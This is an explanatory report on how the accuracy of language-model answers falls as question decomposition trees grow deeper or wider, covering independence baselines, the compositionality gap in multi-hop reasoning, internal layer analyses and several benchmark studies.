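# How Root Accuracy Falls with the Depth and Breadth of Decomposition Trees

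## What depth, breadth and root accuracy mean

A decomposition tree is a plan for answering a hard question in pieces. A person or a program splits the question into subquestions, splits those again if they are still too hard, answers the smallest ones directly, and combines the answers level by level into an answer to the original question. Researchers use such trees with language models, the AI systems that read and write text, to answer harder questions and to make the answers easier to check. Each split also adds places where a mistake can occur, so the final answer may become less reliable as the tree grows. Researchers have run experiments to measure how fast that happens, and some have tried to determine whether the cause is the tree's depth, its breadth or simply the number of steps.

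Take two people in Leeds who want to know the cheaper way to reach Edinburgh. With invented prices, their tree looks like this:

- Is the train or the car cheaper? *The car*
  - What would the train cost in all? *£102*
    - What do two tickets cost? *£90*
    - What does the taxi from the station cost? *£12*
  - What would the car cost in all? *£85*
    - What does the fuel cost? *£45*
    - What does parking cost? *£40*

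Every question here is a node. The top one is the root, and the four that need no further splitting are leaves. The depth of a node is its distance from the root, and the depth of the whole tree is the depth of its farthest leaf, in this case 2. The height of a node is the distance down to its farthest leaf, so leaves have height 0 and this root has height 2. Nodes at the same depth can have different heights. If the travellers split the fuel question into distance and cost per mile, the fuel and parking nodes would both have depth 2, but the fuel node would have height 1 and the parking node height 0.

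The branching factor is the number of subquestions each question splits into, here 2. A tree with branching factor b has bᵈ nodes at depth d, so its breadth depends on both branching factor and depth.

Much of the interest in these trees comes from research on overseeing AI. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a research report on climate change interventions. Few people could judge the whole report, but many more could judge an answer to a question far down the tree, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. In 2018 the non-profit Ought presented a stricter version called factored cognition. A different person handles each question, for perhaps fifteen minutes, and works only from the question and the answers to its subquestions. A bad result would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed.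 Ought considered this a better starting point than unobserved reasoning, but far from a guarantee. The scheme is little use if small steps that look sound often add up to a wrong answer at the top.

### Root accuracy and node accuracy

Root accuracy is the share of top-level questions answered correctly once all the subanswers are combined. Node accuracy is the share of single steps done correctly *when their inputs are correct*. If the travellers put parking at £30 instead of £40, the car total becomes £75, which is wrong, but the addition is correct and the mistake is in the leaf.

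*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) names these cases. A local error is a wrong computation on correct inputs. A propagation error is a correct computation on wrong inputs, like the £75. A restoration error is a right value from a wrong computation, for instance because two slips cancel. Only local errors count against node accuracy. A study that counts all wrong values at each level mixes local errors with propagated ones, so its upper levels will look less accurate than they are.

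Measuring node accuracy properly requires giving the model correct inputs at each step tested. This is easy in Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, because a known strategy determines the correct position before every move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses that property to estimate the success rate per step from a random sample of steps, without running the whole task. Most questions people want to decompose have no known correct answers for their middle levels.

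### Chains and computation graphs

A chain is a tree with branching factor 1. For example, naming the capital of the country where a book's author lives requires identifying the author, then the country, then the capital. Each question after the first depends on the answer to the one before it. A chain of depth 4 has five nodes, since the root is at depth 0. Some papers count the nodes and others count the links between them, and that difference of one matters for short chains.

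Many calculations fit neither a chain nor a tree. Dziri and colleagues illustrate this with 7 × 49, done by the school method. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the carried 6 to get 34, and put 34 in front of the 3: 343. The value 63 goes to two places, the written digit and the carry. In a tree every node feeds exactly one parent, so 63 would have to appear twice. A computation graph lets it appear once with two arrows leaving it. It is a diagram of all the intermediate values, with arrows from inputs to results and no loops, and it has its own formal measures of depth and width. (Dziri and colleagues use "leaf" for the final result of such a graph, the opposite end from the leaves of a decomposition tree.)

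Reusing answers leaves fewer places for an error to start, but a wrong answer then reaches every node that relies on it. Ought proposed storing the answer to each question and returning it whenever the identical question came up again. In an extreme case, where the two subquestions at every node were identical, a tree of depth 4 with 31 nodes would shrink to five distinct questions.

### Three settings

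"Depth" can refer to three different kinds of experiment. In the first, the model must answer immediately, with no visible working. Depth is a property of the question here, and nobody can observe whether the model went through the intermediate answers. In the second, the model writes out its steps before answering, which researchers call chain of thought even when the underlying problem branches. All the steps share one context, so later steps can draw on earlier ones, including their mistakes. The third is a pipeline of separate calls, each with only the material passed to it.

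A model can write a list of subquestions and answer them all in a single call. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* distinguishes this from factored decomposition, where each subquestion gets a fresh context. This report uses "pipeline" only for factored decomposition and treats the single-call method as written steps.

How a model works through a problem can matter more than the problem's depth. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, an early set of tests on OpenAI's GPT-3, used nested arithmetic such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). When GPT-3 answered directly, it got 15.4% right at depth 1, 4.4% at depth 2 and 1.6% at depth 3. With written steps it got 66.4%, 39.5% and 17.2%, so it did better at depth 3 with steps than at depth 1 without them. EleutherAI also tried a pipeline on a harder task in which each function called a simpler one twice. One kind of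 call listed the values needed and another combined them. The pipeline got 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% right at the three depths, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0% for direct answers.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) shows why the number of calls should be distinguished from depth. Santos took a tax problem with five required subtasks and varied only how many workers (separate model calls with their own instructions) shared them. Accuracy was 72.0% with one worker, 83.0% with either two or three, and 77.0% with five. A single agent outside the pipeline reached 75.5%. The subtasks and their order stayed the same, so the depth of the problem can't explain the differences. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 40 invented cases, and none of the main comparisons Santos planned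 in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### The independence baseline

How low should root accuracy be if nothing special happens as a tree grows? The usual yardstick rests on two assumptions. The root is right only if every node is right, and nodes fail independently of one another. The chance that all of them succeed is then the product of their separate chances. If every node has the same accuracy a and the tree has N nodes, the expected root accuracy is

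aᴺ.

Engineers use the same product to calculate the reliability of a machine that stops when any one part fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that at 99% accuracy per step, the product drops below one half at 69 steps.

For a tree in which every question above the leaves splits into b subquestions, down to depth d, the number of nodes is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ, which equals (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) when b is greater than 1. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, reaches the same result from the top down. A tree of depth d succeeds when its root combines the answers correctly and all b subtrees of depth d − 1 succeed, so

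r(d) = c × r(d − 1)ᵇ,

where c is the accuracy of combining and r(0) is the accuracy of a leaf. Setting both to a and working down level by level gives aᴺ again. At a node accuracy of 0.99 the baseline comes to:

| Shape | Depth | Nodes | Expected root accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain | 4 | 5 | 95% |
| Tree, branching factor 2 | 4 | 31 | 73% |
| Tree, branching factor 3 | 4 | 121 | 30% |
| Chain | 120 | 121 | 30% |

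Under these assumptions, a tree's shape affects root accuracy only through its number of nodes. The first three rows have the same depth, but their root accuracy varies widely because their node counts differ. The last two rows have the same root accuracy despite very different depths because both trees have 121 nodes. Raising node accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 would lift root accuracy for those trees from 30% to 89%.

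This makes a plot of accuracy against depth hard to interpret. Each extra level of a tree with branching factor 2 roughly doubles the number of nodes, so accuracy will fall steeply with depth even if depth itself does no harm. Testing whether depth or breadth matters in itself requires comparing trees of different shapes with the same number of nodes.

One good reason to expect shape to matter is that answering a leaf and combining several answers are different tasks. The bushy 121-node tree has 81 leaves and 40 combining nodes, whereas the chain has one leaf and 120 nodes that work on an earlier answer. If leaves were 99% accurate and all other nodes 98%, root accuracy would be about 20% for the tree and about 9% for the chain. Aksu calculates root accuracy for a much weaker system with a branching factor of 3, where leaves are 55% accurate and combining nodes are 90% accurate. Root accuracy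 is 15% after one level, 0.3% after two and less than one in ten million after three.

### Where the assumptions fail

If errors are not independent, the node accuracies give only a range for root accuracy. Aksu shows that when every node must be right, root accuracy is at most the accuracy of the worst node and at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates. For 31 nodes at 0.99, that range is 69% to 99%, and for 121 nodes it is zero to 99%. Santos, who calls the product of the node accuracies "a reference point, not an assumption", explains that root accuracy is higher than the product when errors concentrate on the same hard cases, because more of the other cases are then free of errors. Root accuracy can be lower than the product when errors are spread across cases, or when handing results from one worker to the next creates new errors.

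Errors do cluster. In the written reasoning examined in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the model made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. This clustering makes the baseline too pessimistic for an all-or-nothing task, because a run fails at its first error and later errors make no difference. If those two rates held over a long run, the average error rate would be about 3.3%, and the baseline would predict 35% flawless runs over 31 steps. The actual share would be about 38%, because steps that follow a correct step go wrong less often than average.

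The assumption that every node must be right fails just as often. If the travellers had put the taxi at £22, the train would have cost £112 and the car would still have been cheaper. Dziri and colleagues derive an upper bound on accuracy that allows for such lucky recoveries. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a step that starts from a wrong value lands on the right one with probability at most c, the bound levels off at c/(c + ε) instead of falling to zero. That limit is 50% when ε and c are both 1%, and about 9% when ε is 1% and c is 0.1%. A step that starts from a wrong value can easily reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question by luck, but almost never the right long number, so two tasks with the same tree can have quite different accuracy curves.

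Deliberate repair is another matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a chain of N steps in which a checker accepts or rejects each result and the model retries after a rejection, up to R times in all. If the checker rejects a share ρ of attempts and a share α of the accepted results are wrong, the chance of a fully correct run is at least

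[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

Allowing more attempts per step very quickly reduces the chance that the checker rejects them all, but it doesn't change α, the share of accepted results that are wrong. In the paper's hypothetical example of 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, and the model gets up to 12 attempts per step. The chain then finishes correctly more than 95% of the time. With one attempt per step, it would almost never reach the end. A pipeline's measured root accuracy therefore depends partly on its checker.

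When a task has no single right answer at the root, we can instead count how many findings reach it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a tree in which each leaf produces one finding and every other node summarises what it receives. A finding reaches the root if every summary on its path keeps it. If each summary kept any given finding 99% of the time, a finding four levels down would reach the root 96% of the time, whether the tree had 16 leaves or 81. Breadth still matters, though, because a summary with more inputs has less room for each. The paper reports that, in logs of research agents, a search result made it into the agent's next turn 57% of the time when it arrived alone and 35% of the time when it arrived in a batch of ten.

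## The compositionality gap: knowing two facts but failing to combine them

The smallest tree in which a model has to build one answer on another is a chain of two hops. Take the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. One hop leads from the book to its author, John Boyne, and the next from Boyne to the year 1971. With x for the book, f for the step from book to author and g for the step from author to birth year, the hops are

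z = f(x) and y = g(z),

and the full question asks for g(f(x)). A language model can get z right when the question is only about the book, get y right when the question is only about Boyne, and still give the wrong year for the full question. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in 2022, when they found it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedia facts.

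The independence baseline leaves no room for such a gap, because it predicts a correct root whenever both hops are right. (A single correct reply can be a lucky guess, so stricter studies check that the model knows each fact stably.)

### What the percentage is a share of

Researchers divide the same failures by different totals, so their percentages are easy to misread. Suppose a model answers 100 two-hop questions, and also answers each hop separately:

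| | Full answer right | Full answer wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both hops right | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| At least one hop wrong | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

On 20 questions, the model gets both hops right but fails to combine them. The *overall gap* is the share of these among all questions, P(hops right and full answer wrong), which is 20%. The *conditional gap* is their share of the questions whose hops are both right, P(full answer wrong | hops right), which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap in its text as the overall gap but reports conditional percentages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) divides by the number of wrong answers instead, which gives 20 out of 65, or 31%.

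The choice of gap can reverse a comparison between two models. A better model might know both hops for 90 of the questions and combine them correctly in 63. Its overall gap would be 27%, worse than the first model's 20%, because it knows more pairs of facts that it could fail to combine. Its conditional gap would be 30%, better than the first model's 40%. The conditional gap is therefore the better measure of how well a model combines facts it knows.

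On the five questions in the bottom left cell, the model reached the right answer despite missing a hop, perhaps by guessing or because it had memorised a direct link from the book to the year.

### How large the gap is

Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 two-step tasks, each with 743 to 4,996 examples. Nine of them chain facts, for example from a national park to its country to that country's capital. Three take a word's opposite and translate it, for example from "bogus" to "authentic" to the Spanish "auténtico". Four are arithmetic, such as adding 100 and then doubling. In one of the remaining two, the model drops a word's last letter and reverses the rest, and in the other it rotates a colour's hue and names the result.

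Each prompt contained ten randomly chosen input-output pairs as solved examples, followed by a new input. The prompt didn't describe the task, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick counted only exact matches as correct, and they tested each hop in the same format. Some tasks also work in the reverse order (translate first, then take the opposite), and for those they required the model to get the hops in that order right as well.

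Llama 3 3B, a small open model from Meta, failed on 20% to 100% of the questions for which it had answered every hop correctly, depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of questions on which it got every hop right did not correlate with the share on which it also got the full answer right (r² = 0.00).

For a wider set of models, Khandelwal and Pavlick used four of the tasks with 100 examples each:

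| Comparison | Conditional gap |
|---|---:|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less. The gap did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, even though the larger one had also had extra training in following instructions. The reasoning models still missed some compositions, although they could write up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, far more than they needed to state the intermediate answer. OpenAI doesn't publish how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, so o4-mini's improvement may not be due entirely to written reasoning.

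Some of this gap arises because the prompts gave only examples, and a model that can't tell from ten examples that a rule has two steps will fail even if it could carry out both. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put a plain instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." before the examples, the gap remained but shrank faster with model size and with reasoning, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. They left the OpenAI models out of this second experiment because their outputs were hard to grade with the added instruction, so o4-mini's 18% may include failures to infer the rule.

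The type of intermediate answer makes an even larger difference. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose first and last items might have occurred together in training text, since a model could answer those from a memorised pairing. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. An average gap therefore depends heavily on which questions it includes.

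### Inside the model

All these models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. If a model combines two facts without writing out any intermediate steps, it must do so within these layers. One way to look for this is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors from an earlier layer to show which words would be predicted from them.

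With this method, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 3B reaches right answers in two ways. In the translation tasks, the English opposite became readable in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did, as one would expect if the model first computes f(x) and then applies g. In the task of finding the birth year of a film's director, the director never became readable, even when the model gave the correct year. For 82% of examples, the signal of the intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent.

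The direct route was more common in tasks where the same shift moved every input's vector close to its answer's vector (r² = 0.65 across tasks). In those tasks, the model seems to have learned the two steps as a single relation.

A model may not use a word that can be read from its internal vectors. To test this, Khandelwal and Pavlick took a vector from a run that was translating one word's opposite into German and copied it into a run that was translating another word's opposite into Spanish. The output shifted towards the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite, so the copied vector contained the intermediate answer and the later layers used it.

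Neither route was a reliable sign of success. The strength of the intermediate answer's signal explained only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The intermediate answer was also readable in many of the failures, which suggests that the model had often completed the first hop and failed afterwards.

Longer chains fit the step-by-step picture less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied two older open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with up to four hops. From their counts, Llama's conditional gap works out at 41% for two hops and 59% for both three and four. GPT-J's is 56%, 73% and 81%. For the questions that the models got right, they recorded the earliest layer at which each answer in the chain became readable. In Llama's four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate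 answer at layer 5.6, each at the position in the text where the step-by-step account would place it. This inversion did not appear with two hops. Liu and colleagues conclude that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from later in the chain, and that later layers select among them. If so, some correct answers to long chains are closer to informed guesses than to completed calculations.

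If hops ran one after another, questions with more hops should draw on later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by skipping layers and measuring how much the rest of the computation changed. They then calculated a depth score, the average position of the layers weighted by how much each one mattered. The score did not rise with the number of hops, though they used only 20 questions per hop count. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers did little except refine the choice of the next token. A model that finds the director halfway through its layers may therefore have few useful layers left to look up a birth year.

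### What training has to supply

Commercial models are trained on so much text that nobody can tell whether a particular pair of facts appeared together in it. To control for this, several groups have trained small models from scratch on invented facts.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) made up 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and several attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on short biographies of everyone, in five wordings each, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions. It correctly answered 97% to 100% of one-hop questions, which ask for a single fact, but only 1% of two-hop questions, such as the birthday of someone's friend. That was no better than chance, and models up to six times larger did no better.

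Karmim and colleagues then tried nine kinds of extra training text, always about one group of people only. Some texts named the person in the middle ("Anna's friend Paul was born in May") and others did not ("Anna's friend was born in May"). Some were sentences and others were bare triples of subject, relation and object. Fine-tuning used questions about three quarters of this group, and the test covered the remaining quarter as well as people outside the group:

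| Extra training text about one group | Two-hop accuracy, that group | Two-hop accuracy, everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the middle person | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that don't | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop triples that don't | 71% | 1% |
| Both types of two-hop text, as sentences and triples | 76% | 1% |

Text that spelled out the middle step did not help by itself. The model needed text in the form of the test question, which leaves out the middle person. Even then, it learned nothing it could apply to people it had seen only in single facts, and three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. Since the useful texts combined facts about the same group of people as the test, Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model stored associations about those people rather than acquiring a general ability to combine facts. Adding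 two-hop triples also lowered one-hop accuracy on everyone else to 40%.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two hops needs the exposure by training an eight-layer transformer on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The model saw every fact singly, but only some facts as parts of two-hop questions. It could then answer new two-hop questions if it had already seen the fact in the *second* hop as part of a two-hop question. If it had seen the second fact only singly, accuracy stayed near chance, however familiar the first fact was and however long training lasted.

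Their explanation is based on where the model stores its facts. For a single fact, the lower layers do all the retrieval, and the upper layers only pass the result to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the intermediate answer, which leaves the second lookup to the upper layers. That lookup fails because the second fact is stored in the lower layers, which the computation has already passed, and the upper layers don't hold it in a form that can be looked up.

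If this is right, running the text through the same layers twice should help, because the second pass can use the lower layers again. Zhang and colleagues in effect did this by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, and the model then generalised to all the types of two-hop question it had failed before. In a small side experiment, Csordás and colleagues similarly found that a model with shared layers used more of its depth on the later steps of arithmetic problems than a standard transformer did.

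Models without loops can also learn longer chains. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

The same dependence on exposure appears in larger models already trained on much of the internet. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned several, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts. The models could combine two facts when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they could combine facts that had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but failed completely on facts from separate documents. Most pairs of facts have never appeared in the same document, though facts learned in original training, from many sources and in many wordings, may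 be easier to combine than facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning.

### Facts in the prompt

A pipeline normally puts its subanswers in the model's prompt, so its root accuracy depends more on how well the model combines facts in the prompt than on how well it combines facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly, using open models with reasoning switched off. The researchers drew chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, an open database. In the memory condition, they counted a chain only if the model answered every individual hop correctly, so the shortfall from 100% accuracy in that condition is the conditional gap.

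From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, mixed with 16 decoy chains, and used invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory. All three models then got 100% at two hops and at least 94% at three. Kimi did best on longer chains, with 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could draw on both the prompt and memory, they got 36% to 71% at six hops.

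Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always make two hops easy. In a second test, the prompt listed the links of a random network with 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name a point exactly two links away from a given one. The same three models named a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point at distance two only 9% to 40% of the time. A Wikidata chain has one way forward at each hop, whereas each point in the network has about three links, and the model also has to rule out any point that is only one link away.

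The ability also does not come early in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes perhaps the simplest possible case. The prompt gives three people's birth years, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing would score 33.3%. After training on a trillion tokens, no eight-billion-parameter model reliably beat that with any of the several architectures tested. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested had far more training, which probably explains why they answered two-hop questions so easily when both facts were in the prompt.

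Meng and colleagues added a complication that real documents often bring, a change of language between one fact and the next. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B two documents per question, in any of English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and kept only questions that required both documents. Performance barely changed when the document for the first hop was in a different language from the question. When the second document was, the score fell by 2.8 points for Gemma and by 8.5 on average across four models. (The score, F1, measures the overlap in words between the answer given and the correct one.)

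The failure to combine two correct subanswers accounted for up to 18% of Gemma's wrong answers, with the highest share when the questions and documents were all in Chinese. In four of the five question languages, the share was lower when the documents were in other languages, so there is little sign that a change of language makes the combining itself harder. Gemma more often answered the full question correctly despite failing a subquestion. Among the two-hop questions in Chinese that it answered correctly from documents in mixed languages, it had failed the first subquestion in 33%. As with the unseen film director in Llama, a correct answer at the root does not prove that the model went through the steps.

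Meng and colleagues also tested Gemma on the questions where it had both subanswers but not the full answer, by asking it the subquestions in order and then showing it its own replies. This raised its F1 score from 7 to 40 out of 100, a larger gain than from the standard prompt to think step by step. However, the dataset supplied the subquestions, and a working pipeline would have to generate its own.

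### Frontier models without written reasoning

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, do better from memory than the earlier results would suggest. The relevant test uses facts that models already know but are unlikely to have seen combined. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the number of Colorado's representatives in Congress. Opus 4.5 gets 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions if it can reason first. When models must answer at once, the results are much lower:

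| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4.5 does slightly worse than its predecessor Opus 4, and every model is at or near chance on four hops. The 60% is a considerable improvement, because most of the intermediate answers are numbers, which resemble the years that models could hardly use in the shortcut-free test. Gemini's figures are a little uncertain because users can't turn off its reasoning and have to discourage it in other ways.

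Filler text also raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini. After each question, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information about the question but give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without the filler, Gemini's score fell to 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4's fell to 17% and 5%.

A related pair of tasks separates recalling several facts from using one result to find the next. Asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When they were asked instead to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%, a much larger drop than adding the second fact caused. A model can recall the two facts independently, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

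Looking things up in a table is much easier. When the prompt included tables listing every possible value for each hop, and repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three hops and got more than 75% right on four. It only had to match strings of text, not recall facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results for two newer OpenAI models on a similar lookup test. GPT-5.5 scored 63%, and GPT-6 Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, in chains of up to ten hops.

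Astra has not mastered recall to the same degree. Subramani wrote 24 questions, mostly chains of facts, and put each to Astra and to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with records from OpenAI's interface confirming that neither had used any reasoning tokens. Four of the questions form a ladder. All ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport bears. They differ in how they identify the city, and each adds a hop to the one before:

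| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so the drop from 62% to 20% in the last row seems to come entirely from having to combine facts. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. This was an informal test with hand-picked questions, and the exact percentages could easily change with different ones, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24.

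Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Subramani suspects that the loop gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact from its early layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that Astra cannot take substantially more computing steps in sequence without writing than GPT-4 can. If so, Astra would have to manage its extra hops by using a similar depth better, which could be due to the loop, the training data or the model's size.

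## Accuracy by number of hops in longer chains of facts

Models usually do worse on questions that need more facts. This may be because the facts are harder to combine, or simply because the model doesn't know all of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of knowing each fact, independently of the others. It then knows both facts in a two-hop question 81% of the time, but all the facts in an eight-hop question only 43% of the time. Accuracy would fall by almost half even if the model made no mistakes in combining the facts it knew.

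The conditional gap removes much of this ambiguity by checking each hop separately, but lucky replies can still pass that check, and they affect a larger share of long questions. If 5% of a model's correct replies are lucky, about 10% of the two-fact questions that pass the check will contain a fact the model doesn't reliably know, compared with 34% of the eight-fact questions.

### Two checks before the full question

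Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore added a second check. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Ask for each fact in several different wordings. The model must get it right every time.
2. Ask each subquestion by itself, worded to match the way the fact appears in the full question. The model must get all of them right.
3. Ask the full question. The failure rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that passed both checks.

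The stability check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that would have passed on the subquestions alone. Without it, the failure rates would have been 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher.

The benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of historical events. Each question has 2 to 11 facts and is one of four types. A pair question asks which of two events came first, and a ranking question asks for several events in order. A successor question asks which of several events happened after a given one, and an interval question asks which happened between two others.

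Yu and colleagues call the number of facts "depth", but finding one date doesn't require knowing another. The decomposition tree for a ranking question has one level of leaves below the root, so adding events makes it wider but no deeper. The results are better evidence about combining many facts at once than about following a long chain.

The models were open ones with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Those without any training beyond the initial prediction of text knew too few facts reliably to be tested. That left four models, which could write one to four sentences of reasoning before answering:

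| Model | Fact checks passed | Failure, 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 8B | 87.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.9% | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| DeepHermes 3 8B | 88.0% | 47.4% | 61.9% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 25.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | – |

(The last three columns also include some interval questions with 7, 9 and 11 facts respectively.)

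The first three models know the facts about equally well, yet they failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions. These figures come from only 17, 25 and 19 questions, and DeepHermes did hardly better than a coin toss. In a companion test with 360 short questions per model, the same three models ranked in the same order but differed much less, failing on 0%, 11% and 16%.

With six facts, every model fails on at least two thirds of the questions. Yu and colleagues put the depth at which models fail on half the questions at 3 to 5 facts for the two Qwen models and below 3 for the other two. However, linear interpolation between the rates for two and four facts gives 3.6 for Mistral, one of the other two.

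The steepest rise, between two and four facts, coincides with a change of task, since all the two-fact questions and none of the longer ones are pair questions. A guess is right half the time on a pair, but only one time in 24 on a ranking of four events. Some of the rise therefore comes from switching to questions that are harder to guess correctly.

The results for eight facts are the least certain, since few long questions pass both checks. They come from 11 questions for Qwen3, 37 for Qwen2.5 and 15 for DeepHermes, while Mistral had fewer than five. Qwen3's failure rate at eight facts is 100% in these results but 92% elsewhere in the paper.

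The failure rates are probably overestimated overall. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and in a sample weighted towards difficult cases it accepted little more than half of the answers that a human accepted. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures from their companion tests and attributed 70 of them to grading or formatting. At least one of the others also looks like a correct answer marked wrong. The model being tested was asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, and it correctly named Yuri Gagarin's flight, but the answer key had the Cuban Missile Crisis.

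In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues put invented facts in the prompt, and Qwen2.5 reportedly failed on 32 of the 36 questions for which it had answered every subquestion correctly. However, the figures contradict one another. For one type of question, Qwen2.5 supposedly got 32 of 33 full questions right, yet failed on 11 of the 12 for which it had answered every subquestion correctly. The high failure rate would also be surprising given how well Detkov and colleagues' models handled short chains of facts in the prompt.

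### Task type, written reasoning and training

Splitting Qwen3's results by type of question shows how much the average conceals. The number of questions is in brackets:

| Question type | Failure, 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successor | 38.5% (13) | 88.9% (9) | – |
| Interval | 41.2% (17) | 57.1% (7) | 80.0% (5) |
| Ranking | 92.9% (14) | 83.3% (6) | 100% (6) |

With four facts, the failure rate is 54 percentage points higher for ranking questions than for successor questions. Doubling the number of facts in interval questions raises their failure rate by 39 points. Question type can therefore matter more than the number of facts, though the samples are tiny. Ranking questions are probably so hard because one swapped pair makes the whole answer wrong.

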